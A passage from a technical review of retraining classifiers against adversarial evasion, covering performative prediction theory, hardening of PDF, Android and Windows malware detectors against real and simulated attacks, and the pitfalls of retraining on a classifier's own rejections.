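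This happened because the final training data contained ten overlapping versions of each violating ad, while the adversary can submit only one at a time. An attack model that went straight to a score of 4 would have added one version per ad. RAD would then have kept the threshold above 5 and stopped at the minimum of 20,000 errors. So the old disguises that the proof relies on can also make a classifier reject too much.

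The example exaggerates the problem by using a single score. Real filters use many features, some of which may still separate a disguised ad from an honest one. In Li and colleagues' tests on spam and handwritten digits, classifiers retrained with RAD did about as well as ordinary ones on undisguised inputs, and sometimes better. An operator should still measure the false positive rate after each round, because the guarantee doesn't limit it separately.

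### Retraining on only the latest evasions

Some operators may prefer to train only on recent data, because old attacks seem irrelevant or storage is limited. This can put the classifier into a cycle. Suppose an adversary can advertise a banned product by misspelling its name or by moving the name into an image. The adversary starts with misspellings. The operator retrains the classifier on honest ads and the misspelled ones. The classifier now catches misspellings, so the adversary switches to images.

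The operator now retrains on honest ads and the latest evasions, which all use images. These data contain no misspelled violations, so the filter does not learn from them to reject misspellings. The adversary can go back to its first tactic, and the two sides can repeat this cycle indefinitely.

With cumulative retraining, the second retraining includes examples of both kinds of evasion, so the filter learns to reject both and the adversary has no tactics left. The filter will wrongly reject few honest ads if they rarely misspell product names or put them in images, and more if they often do. With ten tactics instead of two, the operator might need ten retrainings, and if the adversary keeps inventing new tactics, the retraining never ends.

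Evasion and retraining can form a cycle even with a single tactic. In the first threshold example, the adversary has no reason to disguise its ads once the threshold is 5.7, so new violating ads score 8 again. An operator who retrains on only the new data puts the threshold back at 6.5, and evasion resumes. Dalvi and colleagues' simulated spam filter alternated between two performance levels for much the same reason.

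### Committing first

A defender who can predict how the adversary will respond can choose a classifier with that response in mind from the start. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player, the leader, commits to a move, and the other, the follower, sees it and responds. In the first threshold example, a defender who knows that the adversary can lower scores by at most 2 points would immediately choose a threshold between 5 and 6. Minimising adversarial risk means finding the defender's best first move in this game.

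Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, solved this problem exactly for linear classifiers whose features are either present or absent. They wrote it as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables select each adversary's best disguise against the classifier. There are far too many possible disguises to list, so the program starts with a few and adds the adversary's best responses as it runs. To reduce the work further, they grouped the violating examples into 100 clusters and treated each cluster as one adversary.

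The exact method can handle only dozens of features, while RAD can handle thousands. Li and colleagues compared the two on Enron emails, using 30 features, and RAD did nearly as well as the exact method. This suggests that RAD's bound need not lead to bad classifiers, at least when the problem is small enough to run the exact method for comparison.

Like other proactive retraining, RAD can finish before deployment. According to Li and Vorobeychik, periodic retraining on new data and a single retraining on simulated attacks both offer little protection against evasion. In the two-tactic example, a single retraining does not address the adversary's other tactic.

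### When repeated retraining settles down

Many operators nevertheless retrain periodically, and *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) shows when this converges. As before, let D(θ) be the distribution of inputs and labels after authors have responded to the classifier with parameters θ. In each round, the operator collects data from D(θ) for the current classifier and deploys the classifier with the lowest expected loss on those data. A classifier is stable if this procedure returns the same classifier.

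Perdomo and colleagues' theorem has three conditions, each with a number attached:

- The data respond gradually. If the parameters change by a distance d, the distribution moves by at most εd, measured by the average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
- The loss is strongly convex, which means that as a function of the parameters it curves upwards everywhere, at a rate of at least γ.
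- The loss is smooth, which means that its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data.

If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable classifier from any starting point. Suppose two classifiers are a distance d apart. The data they give rise to differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their expected losses differ by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, the minima of the two expected losses are at most βεd/γ apart. Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable classifier by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. If it is 0.9, the same reduction can take 66 rounds.

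These conditions are sufficient for retraining to converge, and Perdomo and colleagues also showed that without any one of them, retraining never converges in some cases. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise gives no guarantee of convergence if one of them fails.

### Does threshold evasion meet the condition?

Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory by simulating credit scoring. Every loan applicant adjusted features such as the number of open credit lines a little in response to the model, and a small change in the model produced a small change in each application. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and failed to converge when they responded strongly.

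An adversary facing a filter behaves differently, because it cares only whether its ad scores below the threshold. In the first threshold example, violating ads score just below the threshold when the threshold is above 6. Once it drops to 6 or lower, disguise becomes useless and their scores return to 8. A tiny change in the threshold can therefore change every violating ad's score by 2 points, so no finite ε satisfies the condition and the theorem doesn't apply.

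The overall response can be smoother when adversaries differ in ability. Suppose each adversary can lower its score by at most a certain amount, and these maximums are spread evenly between 0 and 4 points. Then a small drop in the threshold makes only a few adversaries give up, and the average score of violating ads changes gradually. The operator would still need a suitable loss function, and the adversaries' response would still have to be weak enough. If many adversaries use the same software or the same trick, their ads' scores may all jump at once, as in the original example.

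Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which a sudden response makes stability impossible. Applied to an ad filter, let θ be the estimated chance that an ad containing a certain phrase is violating. If θ is at least 1/2, the filter rejects the phrase, adversaries stop using it, and only honest ads contain it. If θ is below 1/2, adversaries use the phrase so heavily that practically every ad containing it is violating. An operator who retrains on the latest data will therefore alternate forever between estimates of 0 and 1. The loss in this example is strongly convex and smooth, so the instability comes from the sudden response alone.

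Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that such jumps are common wherever people act on thresholded predictions. A stable classifier may then not exist, and finding one that does exist is sometimes computationally intractable. They avoid both problems by letting the operator pick at random from a collection of classifiers. The collection is stable if no single classifier would do better, on average, on the data the collection produces.

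They proved that the successive models of any no-regret learning algorithm form such a collection, no matter how the authors respond. An algorithm has no regret if the gap between its average loss and that of the best single model in hindsight shrinks to zero over time. Retraining on all past data has this property for some common losses, including the squared loss in the phrase example. If the operator's first estimate in that example is 1, the later estimates would be 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, approaching 1/2.

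But the filter's decisions still don't settle. The estimate alternates between 1/2 and a value just below it, so the filter rejects the phrase in one round and accepts it in the next. Adversaries get through about half the time, even though the collection of models counts as stable under the theory. Cumulative retraining worked better in the two-tactic example because one filter could reject both tactics without rejecting many honest ads.

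Using older data can also help in less extreme cases. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, studied retraining on a mix of the latest and earlier rounds of data. They used a different measure of how strongly authors respond. Under that measure, retraining on the latest data alone is guaranteed to converge only if a ratio similar to εβ/γ is below 1. Averaging the last two rounds raised this limit to about 1.155.

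Their credit-scoring simulation is closer to resubmission, because rejected applicants could draw new values for some of their features. Using two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved the change in loss caused by applicants' responses in the early rounds. Longer histories helped further, but by less each time, and computing time and memory grew in proportion to the length of the history.

### Stable classifiers and good classifiers

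If retraining converged, the operator could stop retraining, but the final classifier might still be poor. The best classifier, which Perdomo and colleagues call performatively optimal, is the one with the lowest loss when each classifier is measured on the data that results from deploying it. In a game where the operator picks a classifier and people respond to it, this is the operator's best first move. A stable classifier only has to be the best one for the data that results from its own deployment, and deploying a different classifier might have led to data that could be classified with lower loss.

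The best classifier may not be stable either. In the example where the adversary can lower scores by 4 points, the best threshold is 4 if a miss is 20 times as bad as a wrongful rejection. But this threshold makes disguise pointless, so violating ads go back to scoring 8. In the new data, a threshold of 6.5 would catch every violation and avoid all 196,000 wrongful rejections. An operator who retrains on these data will raise the threshold, and the adversary will start disguising its ads again.

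Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between stable and optimal classifiers is at most 2Lε/γ if the loss is strongly convex with parameter γ and changes by at most L for each unit of change in the data. Here ε measures how strongly the data shift in response to a change in the classifier. The bound is small when the people writing the inputs respond only weakly, but it can be too large to be informative when they respond more strongly.

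*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proved that the only stable classifier can even be the worst one available. A one-parameter model is enough to show this. Let θ lie between −1 and 1, let every data point z equal 0.75θ, and let the loss be θ²/2 − θz. For fixed data, the loss is lowest when θ equals z, so each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 and θ converges to 0. But the loss from deploying θ and letting the data respond is θ²/2 − 0.75θ², or −0.25θ², which is highest at 0.

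This example meets all of Perdomo and colleagues' conditions for convergence, since β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.75. The gap between its stable and optimal parameters is 1, which is within the limit of 1.5 given by their result about distance. An operator watching only the changes between successive models would see them shrink and might conclude that retraining was working.

### Who adapts faster

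In the models so far, the defender either commits first or responds to the adversary's last move. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that how quickly each side adapts relative to the other determines which one leads. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find the messages that work best against it, so the filter leads and the spammers follow. If the operator retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the roles reverse. A spammer's results for the week then depend on how the filter reacts to the new messages, so the spammer does best by anticipating that reaction.

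Zrnic and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a defender who updates much more slowly than the evaders can reach the outcome it would get by committing first. A defender who updates much faster ends up with the outcome it would get if the evaders committed first. Fast retraining can be better for the defender, because it sometimes gains more from the second outcome.

One of their examples is a linear model that predicts a number from people's features. People want high predictions and can shift their features by up to a fixed distance. Suppose that distance is 2 and the true coefficients have length 1. If the model leads, people shift by the full 2 units. The best model given this shift puts little weight on the features, so people gain only 0.4, and manipulation adds 0.4 to the model's loss. If people lead, they know the model will be retrained after they shift by m, which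 leaves them a gain of m/(1 + m²). This gain is largest at m = 1, so they shift by only 1 unit. They gain 0.5, and the added loss falls to 0.25.

Both sides are better off because people hold back when they know the model will quickly discount a large shift. For logistic regression, a common classification method, Zrnic and colleagues found that neither side does worse when the people lead, and both sometimes do better. The difference disappeared in some of their simulations, such as when people could shift their features only slightly.

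An adversary who moves first can also look for violating content that the filter can't block without doing more harm than good. In the example with overlapping scores and equally weighted errors, it could submit all its ads at 4.8. A filter retrained on the latest data would have to reject 39,200 honest ads to stop 20,000 violating ones, so it would let them all through. Fast retraining doesn't stop evasion here, although the operator does no worse than if it had moved first.

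Zrnic and colleagues assume that one side is much faster than the other, that the slower side learns from experience, and that the defender knows the correct labels of new data. The last assumption matters most for filters. If an operator retrains every two hours but takes a month to find and label evasive ads, it responds to the adversary only about once a month. Spammers who change their messages every week would then be the faster side.

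## Does retraining malware detectors on one attack protect them against others?

RAD's guarantee leaves open whether a classifier retrained on one attack also resists others, and experiments on malware detectors have tested this directly.

### Why malware makes a good test

Researchers who disguise malware can check whether it still causes harm by running the file in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine that records what a program does. When someone rewords an ad for a banned product, a person has to judge whether the new version still sells the product.

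Evans (2017), in *Classifiers Under Attack*, described such a check for malicious PDFs. The sandbox opened each altered PDF in a vulnerable version of Adobe Reader, with a simulated network, and checked for the original's harmful behaviour. An altered file without that behaviour did not count as an evasion, even if the detector accepted it.

### Real and simulated attacks

A malware detector converts each file into a list of features and classifies the list. SL2013, a detector for malicious PDFs, checks for 6,087 structural paths, which describe where objects are in the document. It records a 1 for each path it finds and a 0 for each it doesn't.

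A real attack alters the file, and the detector then computes features from the result, whereas a simulated attack changes the features directly and never produces a file. Simulated attacks are fast and need no sandbox, and most of the theory of robust classification assumes them. But the altered features may not correspond to any possible file. For example, a simulated attack can add an object to a PDF while reducing the file's size. The number of changed features is also a poor measure of damage to the malware, since an adversary can add a lot of padding without breaking it, while removing a single script tag may disable it.

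EvadeML, an attack that Evans developed with Weilin Xu and Yanjun Qi, makes random variants of a malicious PDF by deleting, inserting or replacing objects, taking the new objects from harmless PDFs. It discards variants that no longer behave maliciously in a sandbox, keeps the ones the detector scores as least malicious, and alters those again. The attack uses the detector's scores but needs no knowledge of how the detector works.

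### Hardening four PDF detectors

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, compared retraining on EvadeML's attacks with retraining on simulated attacks. For the EvadeML retraining, they used a version of RAD in which, in each round, EvadeML started with 40 malicious PDFs and tried to evade the current detector. The simulated attacks used the same kind of random search over features that Li and colleagues had used with RAD, with a penalty for each change.

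They then ran new EvadeML attacks against every detector, starting from 100 malicious PDFs held out of training. These PDFs came from a set of 500 that Evans's group had picked from 10,980 because the sandbox recognised them reliably, so the results may not carry over to malware that shows no malicious behaviour in a sandbox.

The detector SL2013 originally resisted 16% of the attacks. After the first few rounds of retraining on EvadeML, the attack could still find many new evasions, and it began to fail clearly only after six rounds. After ten rounds, EvadeML could not produce an evasive variant of any of the 40 retraining PDFs, and the detector resisted 96% of the attacks in the final test. Retraining on simulated attacks raised resistance only to 62%.

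The table shows the share of the 100 test PDFs that EvadeML failed to get past each detector. The last column is for a modified simulation, explained below.

| Detector | Original | Retrained on EvadeML | Retrained on simulated attacks | Simulated attacks with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2% | 96% | 100% | not applicable |
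| PDFRate, yes-or-no features | 100% | not needed | 100% | 100% |

Hidost is a later version of SL2013 that merges similar paths. PDFRate relies mainly on a file's content and metadata, such as keyword counts. Simulated retraining worked well on PDFRate, but replacing its numeric features with yes-or-no values stopped EvadeML without any retraining, so the choice of features can matter as much as the choice of training examples.

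Retraining on EvadeML barely affected accuracy on ordinary files, but retraining on simulated attacks reduced it more. For instance, Hidost retrained this way caught noticeably less ordinary malware when Tong and colleagues set its false positive rate below 1%.

### Conserved features

The simulated attacks could change any feature, including ones that the malware needs. Tong and colleagues call a feature conserved if changing it alone would break the malware. They found eight conserved features in SL2013, seven among Hidost's 961 features and four among the 135 in the yes-or-no version of PDFRate. Most concern the objects that hold or launch a malicious script.

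To see why these features matter in retraining, suppose a detector checks only whether a PDF contains a script and whether its author field is empty. A malicious PDF needs the script to work, but its author field is empty only because its maker didn't bother to fill it in. An unrestricted simulation of an attack can remove the script and fill in the author field. The result looks like a harmless PDF to the detector but is labeled as malware in the training data, so the detector either misclassifies it or starts rejecting harmless files. If the simulation has to keep the script, it can only fill in the author field, and training on that example teaches the detector to rely on the script.

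Tong and colleagues repeated the simulated retraining with the conserved features held fixed. SL2013's resistance to EvadeML rose from 62% to 87%, and Hidost's from 70% to 100%. Both detectors also did better on ordinary files than they had after simulated retraining without this restriction.

Statistical methods don't reliably find conserved features, since a feature can predict malware well merely because attackers haven't changed it. When Tong and colleagues used a standard method to choose the eight most useful features for SL2013, only three were conserved. An expert's guess can also be wrong. Holding only the JavaScript features fixed gave SL2013 100% resistance but left Hidost at 53%.

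A detector can't rely on conserved features alone, because harmless files often have them too. A version of SL2013 that used only its eight conserved features resisted every EvadeML attack, but it missed 11% of ordinary malware at a false positive rate of 4%. Tong and colleagues suggest that the presence of a link or attachment might be a conserved feature of spam.

### What happened when the attack changed

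Retraining on EvadeML gave all three detectors that needed retraining at least 96% resistance to that attack. The results were different when Tong and colleagues tested the retrained detectors against attacks not used in training.

One of these attacks was MalGAN, which trains a neural network to add features to malware until the detector accepts it. In most cases, detectors hardened against EvadeML resisted none of MalGAN's attacks, while those hardened on simulated attacks that kept conserved features fixed resisted all of them. Tong and colleagues counted MalGAN as a real attack because it only adds features, which an attacker could do by adding objects to a PDF. However, they did not build the variants as actual PDFs or confirm in a sandbox that the malware would still work.

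Tests on actual files support the same conclusion. The Reverse Mimicry attack hides a malicious script in a harmless PDF. In tests by Tong and colleagues, 376 such files that the sandbox had confirmed as harmful got past most of the detectors hardened on EvadeML. Detectors trained with fixed conserved features resisted the attack better, but it also exposed a flaw in the features, because it could put the script on paths that SL2013 and Hidost don't check.

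Tong and colleagues also wrote an attack that hid conserved features from PDFRate by exploiting a bug in how it reads files. A classifier using only conserved features resisted none of these attacks, and the numerical version of PDFRate hardened on EvadeML resisted 30%. The yes-or-no version, retrained on simulated attacks that left conserved features unchanged, resisted 98%, evidently because it had learned to use other features as well.

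A likely reason for the reversal is that EvadeML's evasions resemble one another. It saves sequences of changes that have worked and tries them on other files. In Evans's experiments, one insertion got 162 of the 500 malicious PDFs past PDFRate, and one sequence of 85 changes got 198 past Hidost. A detector trained on these variants can stop EvadeML by learning to recognise the changes it reuses. The simulated search starts from random points and can change any feature that isn't fixed, so it produces more varied evasions, and a detector trained on them has to rely more on what they have in common.

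Some of the advantage of simulation may also come from having more training examples. Tong and colleagues ran EvadeML on only 40 malicious PDFs per round to save time, whereas their general procedure attacks every malicious file in the training data.

### Hardening that rejects harmless files

A detector can also resist evasion by flagging so many files, including harmless ones, that it is useless in practice. Evans's slides on the 2016 version of Hidost give an extreme example. The original detector had a false positive rate of 0% on two sets of harmless PDFs. After retraining on EvadeML's variants, the rates were 78% and 30%, and after another round they were 85% and 53%.

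The slides don't give a cause, but EvadeML's method suggests one. It inserts parts of harmless PDFs into malicious ones. When the resulting files are added to the training data as malware, the detector may learn to associate those parts with malware and reject harmless files that contain them.

This explanation fits what happened when Evans retrained the detector on the evasive variants and all the harmless samples the adversary had. The false positive rate fell to 7%, and the evasion rate was 11%. This is a large improvement, but if an office received 1,000 harmless PDFs a day, the detector would still wrongly flag 70 of them.

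Tong and colleagues saw no such problem when they retrained their own version of Hidost on EvadeML. At false positive rates close to zero, it caught slightly more ordinary malware than before. The two experiments differed in several ways. Tong and colleagues used a different type of classifier, had 4,476 harmless PDFs in the training data and added only 40 evasive variants per round. They had also found and fixed a bug that made EvadeML compute the wrong features and made SL2013 look more vulnerable than it was. It is unclear whether the bug affected Evans's figures, which come from slides for a talk. The safest conclusion is that retraining on evasive examples can cause many false positives, and that harmless examples containing the same material can prevent most of them.

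### Android detectors in 2022

Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, ran a similar comparison on Android apps and found retraining on simulated attacks even less useful. They, too, retrained on 40 malicious files and tested on 100. Before retraining, MaMaDroid, a detector that analyses how the parts of an app call one another, caught none of the apps disguised by an attack that rearranges their code. Retraining on that attack raised the detection rate to 96%, but retraining on either of two simulated attacks left it at zero.

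In other cases, retraining on simulated attacks made detection worse. A neural-network version of Drebin, another Android detector, caught 61% of apps that disguised their permission requests before it was retrained on one of the simulated attacks, and 50% afterwards. Berger and colleagues suggest that training on unrealistic examples biases a detector towards features that real attacks don't produce.

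When they retrained on one real attack and tested on another, their results were more encouraging than those of Tong and colleagues. For the original version of Drebin, retraining on one attack helped against the others in almost every case. The largest gains were between the two attacks on permissions. For example, retraining on the attack that disguised all of an app's permission requests raised detection of a randomised variant of that attack from 47% to 89%. Retraining on an attack that encrypted text in the app's code did not improve detection of that variant. For the neural-network version, retraining on either of the attacks on an app's code reduced detection of the two permission attacks by five to seven points, which is only five to seven of the 100 test apps.

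These attacks were less demanding than EvadeML because the attackers never consulted the detector. They applied the same kind of disguise before and after retraining, whereas an adaptive adversary would have looked for a new one. Berger and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence of how much different disguises have in common than of how long the protection would last.

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) supports their finding about simulated attacks. It found that training on simulated attacks failed to harden a malware detector, even when those attacks obeyed domain constraints and could make changes four times as large. The simulated attacks changed either a few features or nearly all of them, while the real attack moved in other directions. So ruling out impossible changes, as Tong and colleagues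 did with conserved features, is not always enough. The simulated changes must also resemble those that real attackers make.

### What newer studies add

*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (2024) said the value of such retraining for real malware detection was still poorly understood, partly because many earlier evaluations were weak. Two studies from 2026 tested it more thoroughly.

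In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) retrained seven Android malware detectors against two attacks. Both attacks add harmless code to a malicious app and use the same set of modifications, so any difference in the results comes from how they choose among them. One, APG, works on each app separately and greedily picks the modification that seems most useful. The other, REPLICANT, uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to develop a general strategy for disguising apps. Both attackers had full access to the detectors. The table shows average attack success after 15 rounds of retraining.

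| Detector retrained on | Success of APG | Success of REPLICANT |
|---|---|---|
| APG | 35.6% | 62.4% |
| REPLICANT | 16.3% | 9.9% |

Testing a retrained detector only against the attack used to retrain it can overstate its robustness. After retraining on APG, one of the seven detectors, a random forest, let through 7.8% of APG's attacks but 77.4% of REPLICANT's. After retraining on REPLICANT, it let through less than 4% of either. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the attacks. APG repeatedly uses a small group of modifications, while REPLICANT tries many combinations at random as it learns, so retraining on REPLICANT exposes the detector to more of the possible combinations.

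This result supports the earlier explanation for EvadeML's poor performance. Both attacks in McFadden and colleagues' study were restricted to feasible modifications, so the result also suggests that Tong and colleagues' simulated attacks generalised better because they were more varied. But it doesn't hold in every case. One neural-network detector retrained on REPLICANT still let through 51.2% of APG's attacks, slightly more than after retraining on APG itself.

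Retraining on varied attacks also offers limited protection when they all draw on a fixed set of modifications. When McFadden and colleagues retrained on REPLICANT with only half of the modifications, the attack succeeded 8.7% of the time using that same half and 91.3% of the time using all of them. Retraining on every known modification may therefore give little protection against new ones.

Defenders also can't always generate evasive examples as varied as they would like. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that an attack may find no evasive version of a given file, and that a small malware collection limits how many different examples any attack can produce.

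*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) compares real and simulated attacks on a Windows detector that adapts to new malware every month. The detector converts each program into an image. The simulated attack makes a tiny change to every pixel, and the real attack, MalGuise, rearranges parts of the program without changing what it does. Before hardening, the simulated attack always succeeded and MalGuise succeeded 13% of the time.

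Each kind of retraining worked against its own attack but did not reliably protect against the other. The best detector trained on simulated attacks reduced their success rate to about 3%, and training on recent malware altered by MalGuise reduced MalGuise's success rate to about 5%. But detectors trained on MalGuise still failed against every simulated attack, and most of those trained on simulated attacks did no better against MalGuise than the original detector at false positive rates of 1% and 2%. The failure against MalGuise is more worrying for an operator, because the altered pixels in a simulated attack may not convert back into a working program.

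Retraining could fail even against a larger version of the same attack. A detector trained on small pixel changes let through 2% to 5% of attacks of that size, but about 70% of attacks allowed to make changes up to four times as large. The MalGuise percentages are less certain than they appear, because Li, Akil and Bertino tested only malware that all nine of their detectors had originally caught. In one month, only 54 files met that condition.

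Hardening also had drawbacks in both studies. Retraining on REPLICANT lowered the detectors' average F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month of use. Li, Akil and Bertino also tried using MalGuise to alter their older training malware as well as the recent samples. This reduced attack success by only about two more points, while the share of ordinary malware the detector caught fell by 32 to 44 points and the whole process took 77 times as long as training without a defence.

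Routine retraining does not replace hardening. McFadden and colleagues updated their detectors every month with 400 newly labelled apps, which raised average F1 over three years from 26.7 to 49.8, but REPLICANT still succeeded 98.2% of the time. When they applied the same updates to hardened detectors, attack success rose from 0.1% to 19.4%, so training on ordinary new data had weakened the protection. Including evasive examples in every update kept attack success at 0.6%, with an average F1 of 49.0.

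### Attack the retrained classifier afresh

Those last figures come from attackers whose strategies stayed fixed for all three years. In the earlier hardening test, REPLICANT succeeded 9.9% of the time against detectors retrained on it, compared with 0.1% here. The two tests used different data, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but testing against an attacker who doesn't respond to the new detector will usually make the detector look safer than it is.

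An operator should test a retrained classifier by attacking it again. Checking that it rejects the old evasive examples proves little, because it was trained on them. Examples made to evade a different classifier can also be misleading. Of the 500 PDFs that EvadeML had altered to get past PDFRate, only two also got past the 2013 version of Hidost, which Tong and colleagues call SL2013. But when they ran EvadeML directly against SL2013, it succeeded with 84% of their test PDFs.

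McFadden and colleagues measured the same effect across 1,764 pairings of a target detector with a substitute on which the attacker practised. Apps that had evaded the substitute also evaded the target 43.3% of the time. When the attacker instead applied its learned strategy to the target, with up to 20 queries per app, it succeeded 78.8% of the time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) likewise argues for testing language model defences against attackers who adapt to them.

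Testing a retrained detector only against a new run of the attack used in training is too narrow. After retraining on EvadeML, SL2013 scored 96% against a new run of that attack, and letting EvadeML search for more generations made little difference, but other methods defeated the same detector. The test should therefore also include attacks not used in training, some of them with modifications the defender didn't use. It should also measure false positives on harmless inputs that contain the material attackers borrow, because Evans's retrained Hidost would have looked like a success without that check.

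## What goes wrong when a classifier is retrained on what it rejected?

In the malware experiments, researchers attacked a detector, collected the files that got past it and added them to the training data. An operator who retrains on rejected inputs adds only inputs the classifier caught, so the added data contains no successful evasions.

### What rejected inputs can teach

Retraining on rejections can reduce misses only if failed attempts resemble successful ones. The advertiser in the earlier example can misspell a banned product's name or move it into an image. The filter rejects four versions with different misspellings and accepts a fifth that uses an image. A reviewer confirms that the first four are violations, and the operator retrains the filter on them. The filter may now spot misspellings more reliably, but it will catch the fifth version only if it has also learned something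 that all five have in common, such as the offer. It can fit the training data without learning this, because the misspellings are enough to tell the four rejected ads from legitimate ads.

Rejected inputs are more useful for reducing false positives than for reducing misses, since some of them are permitted inputs that the classifier got wrong. If the retrained classifier rejects fewer permitted inputs, the operator can then catch more violations by making the threshold stricter until the false positive rate returns to its previous level. But before retraining, the operator has to find out which rejections were mistakes.

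### When the classifier labels its own rejections

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1% violate the rules. It catches 90% of the violating inputs and wrongly rejects 1% of the permitted ones.

| | Violating | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 9,000 | 9,900 | 18,900 |
| Accepted | 1,000 | 980,100 | 981,100 |

If the operator labels every rejected input as a violation, 9,900 of the 18,900 labels (52%) are wrong, and retraining on them teaches the classifier to treat permitted inputs as violations. The share of wrong labels is this high, even though the classifier is fairly accurate, because permitted inputs outnumber violating ones by 99 to 1. If 10% of inputs broke the rules, the same classifier would correctly reject 90,000 inputs and mistakenly reject 9,000, so only 9% of the labels would be wrong.

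The operator might also label every accepted input as permitted, which would mislabel the 1,000 evasive examples in the training data. They make up only 0.1% of the accepted inputs, but the classifier would learn the most from them if they were labeled correctly.

When a classifier's own verdicts are used as training labels, they match what it already predicts, so they can't expose its mistakes, but they can make it more confident in them. Suppose a filter's original training data contain 30 ads with a certain phrase, 20 of which happen to be violations. The filter estimates a 67% chance of a violation and rejects ads with the phrase. Over the next month, 2,000 more such ads arrive, but only 200 are violations. The filter rejects all 2,000 and labels them as violations. Retraining on those labels raises its estimate to 99.5%, whereas correct labels would have lowered it to 11%.

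Malware researchers call it self-poisoning when a classifier gets worse by training on its own predictions. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) recounts the case of DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that updated itself with its own predictions to avoid the cost of human labels. When later researchers removed biases from the test, such as an unrealistic ratio of harmless apps to malware, its performance dropped suddenly and severely. An improved version also deteriorated quickly when it learned only from its own labels.

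The damage is sometimes smaller. According to *MORPH* (2024), the improved version was already doing badly as malware changed, and updating it on its own labels lowered its F1 score by a further 2.65%. Human labels for some of the apps reduced the self-poisoning. *LFreeDA* (2025), a detector for Windows malware, is designed without repeated self-training because errors can spread rapidly when the data change a lot.

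Alam and colleagues argue that self-labelling can still work if the operator is selective. Their method keeps the original human-labelled data and each month adds only the files that the detector labels with high enough confidence. It sets separate confidence thresholds for malware and harmless files, because malware changes faster and the detector's confidence on it tends to be lower. It also trains on blends of existing examples, which brings the detector's confidence closer to its actual accuracy. On five datasets of Android, Windows and PDF files, the method consistently outperformed competing self-labelling methods.

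The theory behind this method assumes that malware changes only slightly from month to month, so the current detector labels most of it correctly and the next detector can learn from those labels. An adversary breaks that assumption by finding a disguise that the detector confidently accepts. The method could then add disguised malware to the training data as harmless, despite the high confidence threshold.

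In content moderation, a wrong label may be corrected only after the classifier has been retrained on it. The social network Bluesky attaches labels such as "spam" or "sexual" to posts, and *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) counted 206,724 post labels that the moderation service later reversed. Most of them may have been automated errors that the posts' authors reported. The count doesn't include errors that nobody caught. The median time from a post's creation to the reversal was 21 hours for self-harm labels and 3.4 days for sexual content, but more than six weeks for spam. An operator who retrained every week on uncorrected labels would typically use a wrong spam label about six times before anyone fixed it.

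### Labels that depend on the decision

Human review of all the rejections would correct the 9,900 wrong labels in the example but would not find the 1,000 evasive inputs. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this kind of gap in bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that defendant, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample of all cases.

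Selective labels make new classifiers hard to test as well as to train. If a candidate would catch half of the 1,000 evasive inputs, a test on reviewed rejections would not show it. D'Amour (2025) describes the same difficulty in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*: the data available for evaluating a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve.

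Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants whom a lenient judge released, since their outcomes are known. The model selects the riskiest of them for detention until the share still released matches a stricter judge's. One can then compare how many of the released defendants fail to appear under the model and under the stricter judge. A platform could do something similar by applying a lenient threshold to a random part of its traffic, labelling the accepted inputs and checking which of them a stricter classifier would have rejected.

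Different systems lack different labels. People read the mail in their inbox, so a spam filter's operator can learn about spam that the filter delivered. But if users never open the spam folder, nobody reports the legitimate mail in it. An advertising platform usually has the opposite problem. Advertisers appeal wrongful rejections, but an accepted ad that violates the rules may go unnoticed. Both are cases of one-sided feedback, in which the operator learns the true label only for inputs that received one of the two decisions.

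Sculley showed in *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) that the lack of feedback on rejected messages can severely impair simple learners such as the perceptron, which adjusts its weights only after a mistake. The only mistakes a perceptron spam filter can learn from are spam messages it delivered. Each adjustment makes it more likely to reject messages with similar words, and nothing reverses this because users never see the legitimate mail it rejects. Sculley found that learners which also adjust after narrowly correct decisions could do well without modification. When such a filter delivers a legitimate message it nearly rejected, it becomes less likely to reject messages with similar words.

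Theorists call this problem apple tasting, after a paper by Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. A learner sees a series of apples and can find out whether each one is good only by tasting it. It learns from its mistake when it tastes a bad apple, but when it throws away a good one, it gets no evidence that it was wrong and may keep throwing away similar apples indefinitely. A good learner therefore has to taste some apples that it expects to be bad.

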